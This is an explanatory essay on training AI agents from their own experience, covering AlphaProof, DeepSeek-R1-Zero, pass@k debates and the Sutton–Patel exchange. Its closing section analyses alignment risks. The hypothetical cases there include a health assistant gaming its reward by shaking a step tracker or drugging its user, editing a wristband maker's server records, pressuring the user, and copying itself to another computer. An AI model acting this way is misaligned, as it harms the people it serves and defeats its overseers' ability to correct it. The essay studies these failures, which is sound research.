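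A network can also make accurate predictions with a poor model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on directions from New York taxi rides. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street maps implied by their answers contained roads that do not exist. Networks trained on efficient routes became much less reliable when forced to take detours. A network trained on random routes coped better, probably because it had seen the results of a wider range of turns. This supports Sutton's emphasis on trying things out, since a record of sensible choices contains little information about what happens after unusual ones.

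A 2025 study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, is closer to the essay's example of Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on simulated orbits predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning the law of gravity that produces them. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied an incorrect law, which differed from one set of solar systems to another.

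All of these networks learned from fixed records, so the results don't show what the same kind of network could learn from the consequences of actions. Meta trained its Code World Model, a language model released in 2025, partly on records of running programs, with the values of the variables after each line, and on records of agents' commands and the computer's responses. Such a model learns to predict what a computer will do, as well as what a person would say about it.

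## What have agents trained on their own experience achieved so far?

Agents that learn from their own actions have achieved most of their strongest results so far in environments where a computer can easily run millions of trials and each trial has a definite result. Running a program and checking a proof are two examples of such trials.

### AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a small, trusted program can check. The user enters commands called *tactics*, such as one that starts a proof by induction, and after each one Lean displays the goals that remain. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write such proofs. The state is the list of assumptions and remaining goals, and the action is a tactic. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter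 proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal in two, only the longer branch counts. If the branches need three and seven more tactics, the return from that point is −7 instead of −10, which favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof learned from people before it learned from its own attempts:

1. Its network, which has 3 billion weights, learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text.
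2. The network then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs.
3. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, which gave about 80 million formal problems. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could try to disprove it.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these problems with a search that the network guided. It trained on the attempts that Lean accepted and discarded the failures. A tenth of its training data at this stage still came from Mathlib.

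Silver and Sutton's figures of a hundred thousand human proofs and a hundred million generated ones are hard to match to this account, which gives the numbers of human steps and formal problems instead. Their essay also leaves out the 300 billion tokens of text and the million problems that people had written. AlphaProof's own experience probably far outweighed the human proofs it imitated, but it still got its mathematical language and most of its questions from people.

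The main phase of trial and error used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI), equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. AlphaProof's success rate on new problems rose steadily from the level it had reached through imitation. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while trying to solve it. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on these along with the original. The results in the last two rows of the table include this extra training.

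| Computation per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems solved | Putnam (university competition) problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best other system in the comparison solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each took two or three days of extra training. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. It relied on experts to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and on Gemini to generate hundreds of possible answers to problems that required one. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong answers.

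AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of past Olympiad problems in combinatorics even with extra training, compared with 75.7% in number theory. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematicians invent new ones. The AI proofs of 2026 went well beyond competition problems, but the systems that produced them combined reinforcement learning with far more pretraining on human text than AlphaProof had.

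### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied the same idea to ordinary written mathematics. They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a large pretrained language model. They skipped the usual step of showing the model worked solutions before reinforcement learning, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it tried.

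For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. An algorithm called GRPO then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. R1-Zero uses the group's average in place of a learned value function, one of the central tools of reinforcement learning, which RLHF also does without, according to Silver and Sutton.

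Over 10,400 updates, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often, although the reward depended only on the final result and its format.

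The resulting model, R1-Zero, was less good at following users' instructions. When the developers started again with a few thousand examples of conversational, human-style reasoning, the score on an instruction-following test rose from 46.6 to 71.7, but the AIME score fell to 59.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of examples. After further training, including more reinforcement learning, the final R1 model scored 83.3 on the instruction test and 79.8% on AIME. On a Chinese high-school olympiad, the score fell from 88.1% to 58.0% after the human-style examples and recovered only to 78.8% in the final model.

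The method needs a reliable way to check the model's answers. For tasks such as writing, the developers used human-annotated examples and only brief reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to exploit a reward that another model computes. Guo and colleagues call reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

### Inventing the problems and the learning rule

R1-Zero still depended on people for its questions and answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the model tries to work out one of the three from the others. It predicts the output, finds an input that would produce the output, or writes a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Running the program in Python shows whether the answer is right.

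The model also earns a reward for setting good problems, equal to 1 minus the share of its own attempts that succeed. If it solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, it earns 0.75. If it solves the problem every time or never, it earns nothing, since it would learn little from either. It started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although the model had practised only on programs. The trained model's overall score was 50.4, 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people.

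The "zero" refers only to this last stage, because Qwen had already learned from a very large body of human text. The gains depended a good deal on the starting model. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while a Llama model with 8 billion gained 3.2. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three kinds of problem themselves and excluded programs with random results, so the model could explore only the kinds of problem they had made easy to check.

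In all of these projects, people designed the algorithm that turned experience into new weights. The paper *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which Silver co-authored, describes training a neural network to do that job. The researchers created a large population of agents, each in its own environment, that all used the learning rule computed by the network. The network started with random weights, so the rule was useless at first. The researchers repeatedly measured how well the agents did and adjusted the network in the direction that would have made them do better.

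Agents under this rule also make predictions whose meaning nobody has specified in advance. Some of these turned out to indicate that a large reward was coming, or how random the agent's future choices would be. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on two collections of games not used to discover it. The researchers then used all three collections to discover another rule, which they tested on other games, such as the dungeon game NetHack. According to Oh and colleagues, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing algorithms on several difficult tests, and improved as the number and variety of training environments grew. This extends the argument of "The Bitter Lesson" to learning algorithms, but so far only in games, which supply a score and can be restarted at any time.

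### New abilities or better odds?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning has raised language models' scores mostly by helping them solve more often the problems they could already solve sometimes, rather than by teaching them to solve new ones. Some of these researchers also worked on *Absolute Zero*.

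Their test, *pass@k*, gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. The average scores are:

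| Attempts per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, no matter how many times it tries.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the set than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest arithmetic problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning.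 Models that learned from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, often became able to solve new problems.

The GRPO formula may explain this. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, each gets an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems beyond its ability, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

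They tried to overcome this with a little help from a teacher model. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability, then trained it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit. They followed this with ordinary reinforcement learning and ran the whole cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher changed it by −0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The limit can therefore move, but in this experiment the new ideas came from the teacher, not the model's own experience.

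Another reply is that the training was too short. Cai and colleagues mention evidence from a project called ProRL that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. They also cite studies that grade the reasoning as well as the final answer and find that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning.

AlphaProof provides stronger evidence against a general limit. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search, so training had done more than reduce the number of attempts needed. AlphaProof had advantages that the models in Yue and colleagues' study lacked. Its search could find proofs that the network would rarely have written unaided, and its 80 million problems probably included some at the edge of its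 ability at every stage of training.

A new ability is also harder to distinguish from better odds in long tasks. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time. Given enough attempts, the 90% model would already pass a pass@k test on this proof, but only the 99% model could be of much use to a mathematician. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about the modest training runs they examined, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do in general.

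### Learning without an answer key

An agent usually can't tell from a website whether it has filled in a form correctly, so there may be no reward to learn from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, train agents on the results of their actions instead of on rewards. They start with recordings of experts doing tasks such as booking a flight. At each step, a language model proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry them out and save the results. Entering an invalid date, for example, might produce an error message.

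The researchers use the results of the model's own actions in two ways. In the first, the model learns to predict what each action leads to, then learns to imitate the expert. In the second, the model compares the results of its own actions with the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. The researchers then train it on the explanation together with that choice.

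Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments, which included websites, software tools and simulated homes. They matched or exceeded it with half the expert data or less. Where a reward was available, reinforcement learning also worked better on models first trained with these methods. But both methods always treat the expert's action as correct, so without later reinforcement learning the agent has no obvious way to find a better one. Zhang and colleagues present the approach as a bridge between imitation and full learning from experience.

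Developers of live products face a similar problem and rely on users to judge the results. Retraining on users' behaviour has improved Cursor's code suggestions and Tencent's CodeBuddy, which shows that a product can keep improving from use without anyone resetting its environment. The gains are modest compared with R1-Zero's.

A company that builds on another developer's model usually can't retrain it, but it can save what an agent has learned as text. Evolver, a system from the company EvoMap, turns the record of a task into short instructions with notes on when to use them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evolver*, tested two agent programs, each with two different models, on the same 80 coding and research tasks, for 320 runs in total. They then restored each task to its starting state and repeated every run with the saved instructions. The number of successful runs rose from 266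 to 280, and the agents used 24% fewer tokens. Only one run went from success to failure. But the system gave priority to instructions from the agent's first attempt at the same task, so the experiment shows that the instructions help on a second try but doesn't test whether they help with new tasks.

### People and agents at unfamiliar games

An agent may also do well on a second try because it already knew the relevant facts from pretraining. To rule this out, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench* with hidden rules that are new or contrary to common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. Each player has five attempts at a game, or ten if it is especially hard, and sees a score after each one. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts but the rules stay the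 same. The agents have fixed weights, so they have to learn from notes or records of earlier attempts.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

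Li and colleagues emphasise that the top people scored higher than any agent. The best human result was higher, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly above the average of the top three human results (79.1), and its average attempt was better than those of the top human groups. The table includes only the people with the highest peak scores, so it doesn't show how an ordinary player would compare.

The gains come from experience. When the researchers erased the agents' memory between attempts, Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 got worse by 5.1. When they could read full records of earlier attempts, the models improved by 16.9 and 11.4 points. Full records sometimes worked better than summaries. In a game about making gems, for example, one agent responded to a failed combination of ingredients by writing itself a general rule that also excluded a combination that would have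 worked. Full records were the best method overall for Kimi K3, but Claude Opus 5 scored higher with a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt.

The agents explored less than the best human players and often repeated a strategy that partly worked. They could also learn a rule without planning well enough to use it. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent worked out how to put guests in safe rooms, then filled the rooms in an order that left no safe room for a later guest.

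### Which of the four changes have these systems made?

The table compares these systems with the four changes that Silver and Sutton expected in 2025. "Planning from experience" includes ways of reasoning that a model learned from the results of its own attempts.

| System | Long stream | Grounded actions and observations | Grounded reward | Planning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | No | Yes, in Lean | Yes, proof checker | Yes, search with learned values |
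| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | No, text answers only | Yes, known answers and software tests | Yes, in words |
| *Absolute Zero* | No | Partly, Python runs its programs | Yes, results from Python | Yes, in words |
| Agents with discovered learning rules | No | Yes, in games | Yes, game rewards | Partly, new kinds of prediction |
| Early experience | No | Yes, websites and tools | No reward | Partly, predicted results |
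| Cursor's code suggestions | Partly, data pooled across users | Partly, edits to code | Partly, users' responses | No |
| Learn2Play agents | Partly, up to ten attempts | Yes, in text games | Yes, game scores | Partly, with fixed weights |

No system in the table has all four features. AlphaProof comes closest, with three, but it operates only within Lean. None has its own continuous stream of experience lasting months, and the four systems that made the largest advances during training all used environments that could be reset at will and rewards that were assigned automatically.

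That pattern has two possible explanations. One is that researchers succeeded in these environments because they are easy to experiment in, in which case more effort could bring progress elsewhere. Lyft's matching system supports this view, since it learns from live results even though it can't rerun a journey. But it makes only one narrow kind of decision and can measure the results soon afterwards.

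The other explanation is that the methods need resets. GRPO compares 16 answers to the same question, and early experience tries several actions from the same point in a task. A health assistant with a single user can do neither, because it can't go back to an earlier evening and try something different.

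## Can a language model be the starting point, or must learning begin from scratch?

All the systems in that comparison, except the game-playing agents with discovered learning rules, started from a network trained on human text. Silver and Sutton allow such a start. They describe the technology of 2025, with well-chosen algorithms, as a sufficient foundation, and their leading example, AlphaProof, imitated human proofs before it found its own. In this moderate version of the proposal, an agent can begin as a language model as long as it then learns mainly from experience.

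In the strict version, the agent learns from experience from the start. Silver and Sutton have each founded a company that leans toward this version, but the companies are strict about different things.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first main round of investment), as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why the investment firm Sequoia Capital co-led the round and sum up Ineffable's method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is supposed to discover everything for itself, from basic movement to language and physics. Silver had long argued that only reinforcement learning could take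 AI beyond human knowledge, according to Fortune (2026).

Some of Silver's record is evidence against starting from scratch, although the investors cite that record in support of it. Huang and Lin credit the removal of human pretraining with raising AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Most of that gain came before the human games were removed. Silver's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero gives that program a rating of 5,185, and gives 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program that used much the same algorithm but started from human games. Lightspeed, the other lead investor, presents AlphaProof as a further step away from imitation, but AlphaProof went back to pretraining on human text after MuZero had already learned its games without human examples.

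Ineffable had published no paper, benchmark result or demonstration by November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026), a forecast that draws on interviews and job advertisements. The forecast describes plans for simulated worlds on the scale of a large online game, where millions of agents with simple objectives would interact and might develop trade, communication and tools. In October, Silver predicted strong evidence for the approach within a year, according to a companion FutureSearch forecast (2026).

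Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. Constantin reported that Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), the company says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and it hopes eventually to run an agent with a trillion parameters (weights) on 20 watts. Javed said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that just keeping a trillion parameters in today's memory chips would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks the goal could be possible in five to ten years. Oak Lab doesn't appear to have announced any technical results yet.

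Oak Lab is less strict than Ineffable about human data. Javed said on the same podcast that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that he objected only to stopping the learning afterwards. He wants to train a network from scratch, which he called a new foundation model, but his argument doesn't require him to exclude human text from its training.

The founders also disagree about simulation. Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that a simulated world is always far smaller than the real one and depends on the people who build it. A host objected that several companies had trained self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing differences between the simulator and the road. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator (a world model) and correct it from experience.

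This is a serious objection to Ineffable's plan. The company would keep human data out of the agent's training, but its engineers would put their own knowledge into the world where the agent trains. Millions of learning agents might make that world more complex than its designers intended, much as self-play produced Go strategies that nobody had programmed. But the world still wouldn't contain Spanish or a user's knee injury, so an agent trained there would have to learn about people before it could work as a tutor or a health assistant.

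### Can imitation give an agent prior knowledge?

Sutton made a more fundamental argument against starting with a language model in his September 2025 interview with Patel. Patel had suggested that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Patel agreed that most computation would eventually go into learning from experience, but he saw no reason why that learning couldn't begin with a language model.

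Sutton's reply runs roughly as follows:

1. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about something, so there has to be a truth for it to be about.
2. For actions, reward defines the truth. The right thing to do is whatever brings the most reward.
3. A language model learning to imitate text has no reward that depends on the effects of what it says. Nothing makes one sentence the right thing to say.
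4. What the model learns therefore can't be prior knowledge about how to act.

Patel said that the model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that a goal has to involve changing the world, and that predicting a token has no influence on which token comes next.

Even if one accepts Sutton's definition of a goal, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can acquire a belief before it has any way to test it. For example, a model may have read that Spanish tutors usually teach the present tense before the past. During pretraining, this is only a fact about tutors. Once the model works as a tutor, with exam results as its reward, the fact gives it a first guess about what to teach, and it can use the results to check that guess. Sutton said in the interview that people can give a reinforcement learning agent knowledge about what to do, since the agent can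 check it against the reward.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a practical example of learning that starts from a language model. It had no goal in Sutton's sense until reinforcement learning began, but pretraining had already enabled it to solve some competition problems, so there were correct answers to reward. When Patel raised a similar example, a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics was different because a mathematician works out the consequences of known assumptions, while an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions lead to. That difference is a good reason not to expect equally fast progress in medicine or robotics, but it doesn't show that imitation is useless as preparation for either.

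Sutton's historical argument is harder to dismiss. He told Patel that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then applied a method that scales. This wasn't a bad idea in principle, he said, but in practice it had always turned out badly. He speculated that people get psychologically locked into using human knowledge. Javed gave Sequoia Capital a commercial version of the argument. New learning algorithms, he said, will perform worse than existing ones at first, and a company that depends on its current product can't accept that.

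The record since 2025 only partly supports this. Language model developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning rather than relying on imitation alone. But most still freeze a model's weights before release, which is the practice Sutton and Javed most want to change.

### Children, songbirds and zebras

Sutton also thinks supervised learning has no counterpart in nature. Patel objected that children imitate, for example by trying to copy the sounds they hear from their mothers. Sutton replied that infants wave their hands, move their eyes and make noises, and nobody gives them examples of which muscles to use. He considered school an exception and thought no one should base a theory of learning on it. He also said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

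Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from finding the animal to making the meat safe to eat. No one could work out all of them alone, so young people copy their elders and perhaps make small improvements. Sutton agreed but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction. Patel was more interested in the copying because he thought it let humans do things other animals can't, such as going to the moon.

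They were partly talking about different kinds of imitation. A child who hears the word "Paris" has an example of the sound but not of the movements that produce it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a very different sound would come out. Young zebra finches learn to sing in a similar way, memorising an adult's song and then practising for weeks until their own resembles it. In both cases, the learner has an example to aim for and finds out how to produce it by trial and error.

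Human writing gives a language model, which learns from text and also produces it, direct examples of the kind of output it produces. Infants get no such examples of the muscle commands they need. Sutton's point about infants is therefore a better argument against expecting a robot to learn to walk from descriptions of walking than against using human writing to train a system that writes.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, questioned the comparison with animals on different grounds in "Animals vs Ghosts", an October 2025 blog post. A zebra can run after its mother soon after birth, which it couldn't do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, like an untrained reinforcement learning agent. Evolution has already prepared its brain, so animals do have something like pretraining. Developers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy described pretraining on text as a crude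 substitute for it. Pretraining on text produces something more like a ghost of human writing than an animal, but it gives reinforcement learning a starting point.

Karpathy is right that a newborn zebra is not a blank slate, but this doesn't mean that an artificial agent has to start with human knowledge. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or some 750 megabytes for the entire body. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights, which take up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each, and large language models are hundreds of times bigger. DNA can't hold that much detail, so much of what evolution provides must be the brain's general layout and its ways of learning. Evolution found these by trial and error, with survival and reproduction as something like a reward. Researchers can also search for better ways of learning, as Oh and colleagues did when they trained a network to discover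 learning rules, but they can't run a search as long as evolution's.

Sutton suggests another way to avoid starting every agent from nothing. Every child has to learn about the world again, but developers could let one agent learn and then copy it as the starting point for the next. He told Patel that this would be a huge saving and much more important than learning from people. The first agent would still need some way to begin.

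### How much can a reward teach?

The first agent would face a problem that Ord and Patel each pressed in essays in late 2025: an agent that rarely succeeds gets very little information from its reward. If an attempt passes with probability p and the agent observes only whether it passed, the result carries on average

I(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. At a success rate of 1%, a pass is surprising and carries 6.64 bits. A failure is expected, so it carries only 0.0145 bits. The average per attempt is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

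| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 47,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 15.6% (R1-Zero's base model) | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 |

An agent that writes 10,000 tokens of code and then fails a test learns no more from the result than one that writes ten tokens, but in pretraining the model can learn from every token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens carry about 11,000 bits that the model did not predict. That is over 100,000 times as much information as a pass-or-fail result provides at a 1% success rate. Ord put the general gap between the two methods at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

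These numbers strengthen Patel's case for starting with a language model. Suppose an untrained network picks tokens at random from 100,000 possibilities, and the correct answer is ten tokens long. It will produce that answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so in practice it will never receive a reward it can learn from. R1-Zero's base model, by contrast, already succeeded often enough to learn something from most attempts.

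AlphaGo Zero also started from random play, but it avoided this trap because its opponent was equally bad. It won about half its games from the start, so each result carried about one bit of information. Its search also supplied a training target for every move, not just for the whole game. Ineffable's competing agents might benefit from evenly matched opponents in the same way. This is the best technical reason to think that learning from scratch could work outside board games, though many useful tasks, such as treating a sore knee, have no opponent.

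Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of the information in a page of code concerns arbitrary choices, such as variable names, while a test result concerns exactly what the developer wants. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra made this point in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to a summary by 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that a model imitating worked solutions has to match every token, so noise outweighs the important part, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from whether its answer was right. He also thought that training on synthetic reasoning beforehand takes a model about 80% of the way to its final level.

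Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, said in the same discussion that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%. One possible reason, based on the table, is that each attempt carries about ten times as much information at a 10% success rate as at 0.5%. O'Neill also said that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights very little, which protects its existing abilities but limits how much new knowledge the training can add. This limit matters more to the strict version than to the moderate one, because an agent that starts from scratch has to acquire all its knowledge.

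### Learning from everything else

Sutton told Patel, "We learn from all the data", meaning that an agent learns from its sensations as well as its reward. He regards the reward as a small but crucial part of what the agent's world model must predict.

Suppose the Spanish tutor has to learn which of 10,000 Spanish words goes with which of 10,000 meanings. If all the pairings are equally likely at first, the correct one takes about 118,000 bits to specify. At 0.08 bits per lesson, the tutor would need some 1.5 million lessons to learn it from pass-or-fail results alone. If the tutor can instead learn vocabulary by listening to people speak Spanish and predicting what they will say, it needs the reward only to learn which ways of teaching work.

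Sutton's reply therefore refutes the claim that all reinforcement learning agents must learn slowly, but it doesn't apply to a system like R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning stage used only the reward. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on early experience do learn to predict the results of their actions, but they started as language models. OaK, Sutton's design for an agent that does all of this from a single stream of experience, isn't yet a working system.

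His reply also does not solve the problem of exploration. An agent can learn only from the situations it reaches, and one that acts at random may reach only uninteresting ones. In Sutton's maze experiments, Dyna could plan a route to the exit only after it had found the exit by chance. A bonus for trying new actions helps in a maze, but there are far more ways to produce meaningless text or crash a robot than to do anything useful.

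The reply also weakens his case against language models. If an agent gets most of its knowledge by predicting what it will observe, then predicting text looks like an easy way to get some of that knowledge early. A tutor that learns Spanish by listening to people is also learning from human data. The remaining difference is that the tutor can ask a question, see whether it has been understood and correct itself. Javed told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn about human culture as part of their experience, but an agent could do that whether or not it had first been trained on a large body of text.

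Ord had wondered whether DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game because of the shortage of information. Patel asked Sutton, who said the researchers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in one world, in which chess and Atari are different situations. But he added that no existing method reliably makes a network generalise well from one situation to another, and that when a network does, it is because researchers have found a representation that works.

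Patel thought language models were a counterexample, since they had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what was in their training data, and that a problem with only one solution doesn't test whether a model generalises well. Patel then pointed to programming, where many designs would work and the models had become better at choosing good ones. Sutton credited the people who keep adjusting the models until they generalise. Even if he is right about the cause, a developer who starts with a language model benefits from those adjustments, while one who starts from scratch has to find another way to get the same breadth.

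## What would an agent trained this way come to want?

An agent trained from scratch would also lack the habits that a language model picks up from human writing, such as helping when someone asks for help. If it is trained only on rewards, it learns whatever habits bring reward. Saying that it "wants" something means that its policy and value function steer it towards some outcomes and away from others. Specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or reward tampering may lead it to pursue outcomes its designers did not intend.

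### Gaming, misgeneralisation and tampering

*Specification gaming*, or *reward hacking*, means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, illustrates this with reward signals the essay suggests. If the health assistant's reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the assistant could increase it by taking the user's tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on hours of sleep, the assistant could drug the user to make her sleep longer.

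Suppose a daily walk records 8,000 steps and adds 2 points to the user's fitness, while an hour on the paint shaker records 40,000 steps and adds nothing. Switching from the walk to the shaker raises the measured reward, steps, but lowers the true reward, fitness. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a measured reward *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward, and show that unhackable rewards are very rare. An agent's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it gets into each situation. If two rewards weight the situations differently, some change in behaviour will nearly always raise one total and lower the other. Leaving terms out of the reward usually doesn't help. The result doesn't show that an agent will find such a change.

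In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations, even if the reward is exactly right. Suppose the assistant is rewarded for how well its user sleeps, and all its early users work during the day. They sleep best when they go to bed by ten, so its value function assigns +4 to the advice "lights out by ten". Its next user is a nurse on night shifts, for whom the same advice brings a reward of −1 each time. If the assistant moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the estimate takes 16 nights to fall below zero.

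Langosco and colleagues produced a similar effect in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

An agent that never stops learning can correct such mistakes, which is an advantage of the 2025 proposal. But Byrnes points out that the correction comes only after the agent has acted. That is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

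*Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the reward. The assistant might edit the heart-rate records on the wristband maker's server, or pressure the user into reporting that she is satisfied. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The paint shaker comes close to tampering with inputs, so the boundary between gaming and tampering isn't sharp.

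### Byrnes's argument about motives

Byrnes works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents that plan with a model of the world. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will be of this kind, but not that they know how to make it do what users want. His argument about motives runs as follows:

1. An agent that watches people learns facts about them, but it doesn't acquire their values.
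2. Language models are different because pretraining turns what people wrote directly into what the model writes. Their apparent kindness is mostly inherited from people.
3. An agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reward has no such inheritance.
4. People care about one another because of innate social drives, which act as part of the brain's reward function. Nothing in the rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest does the same job.
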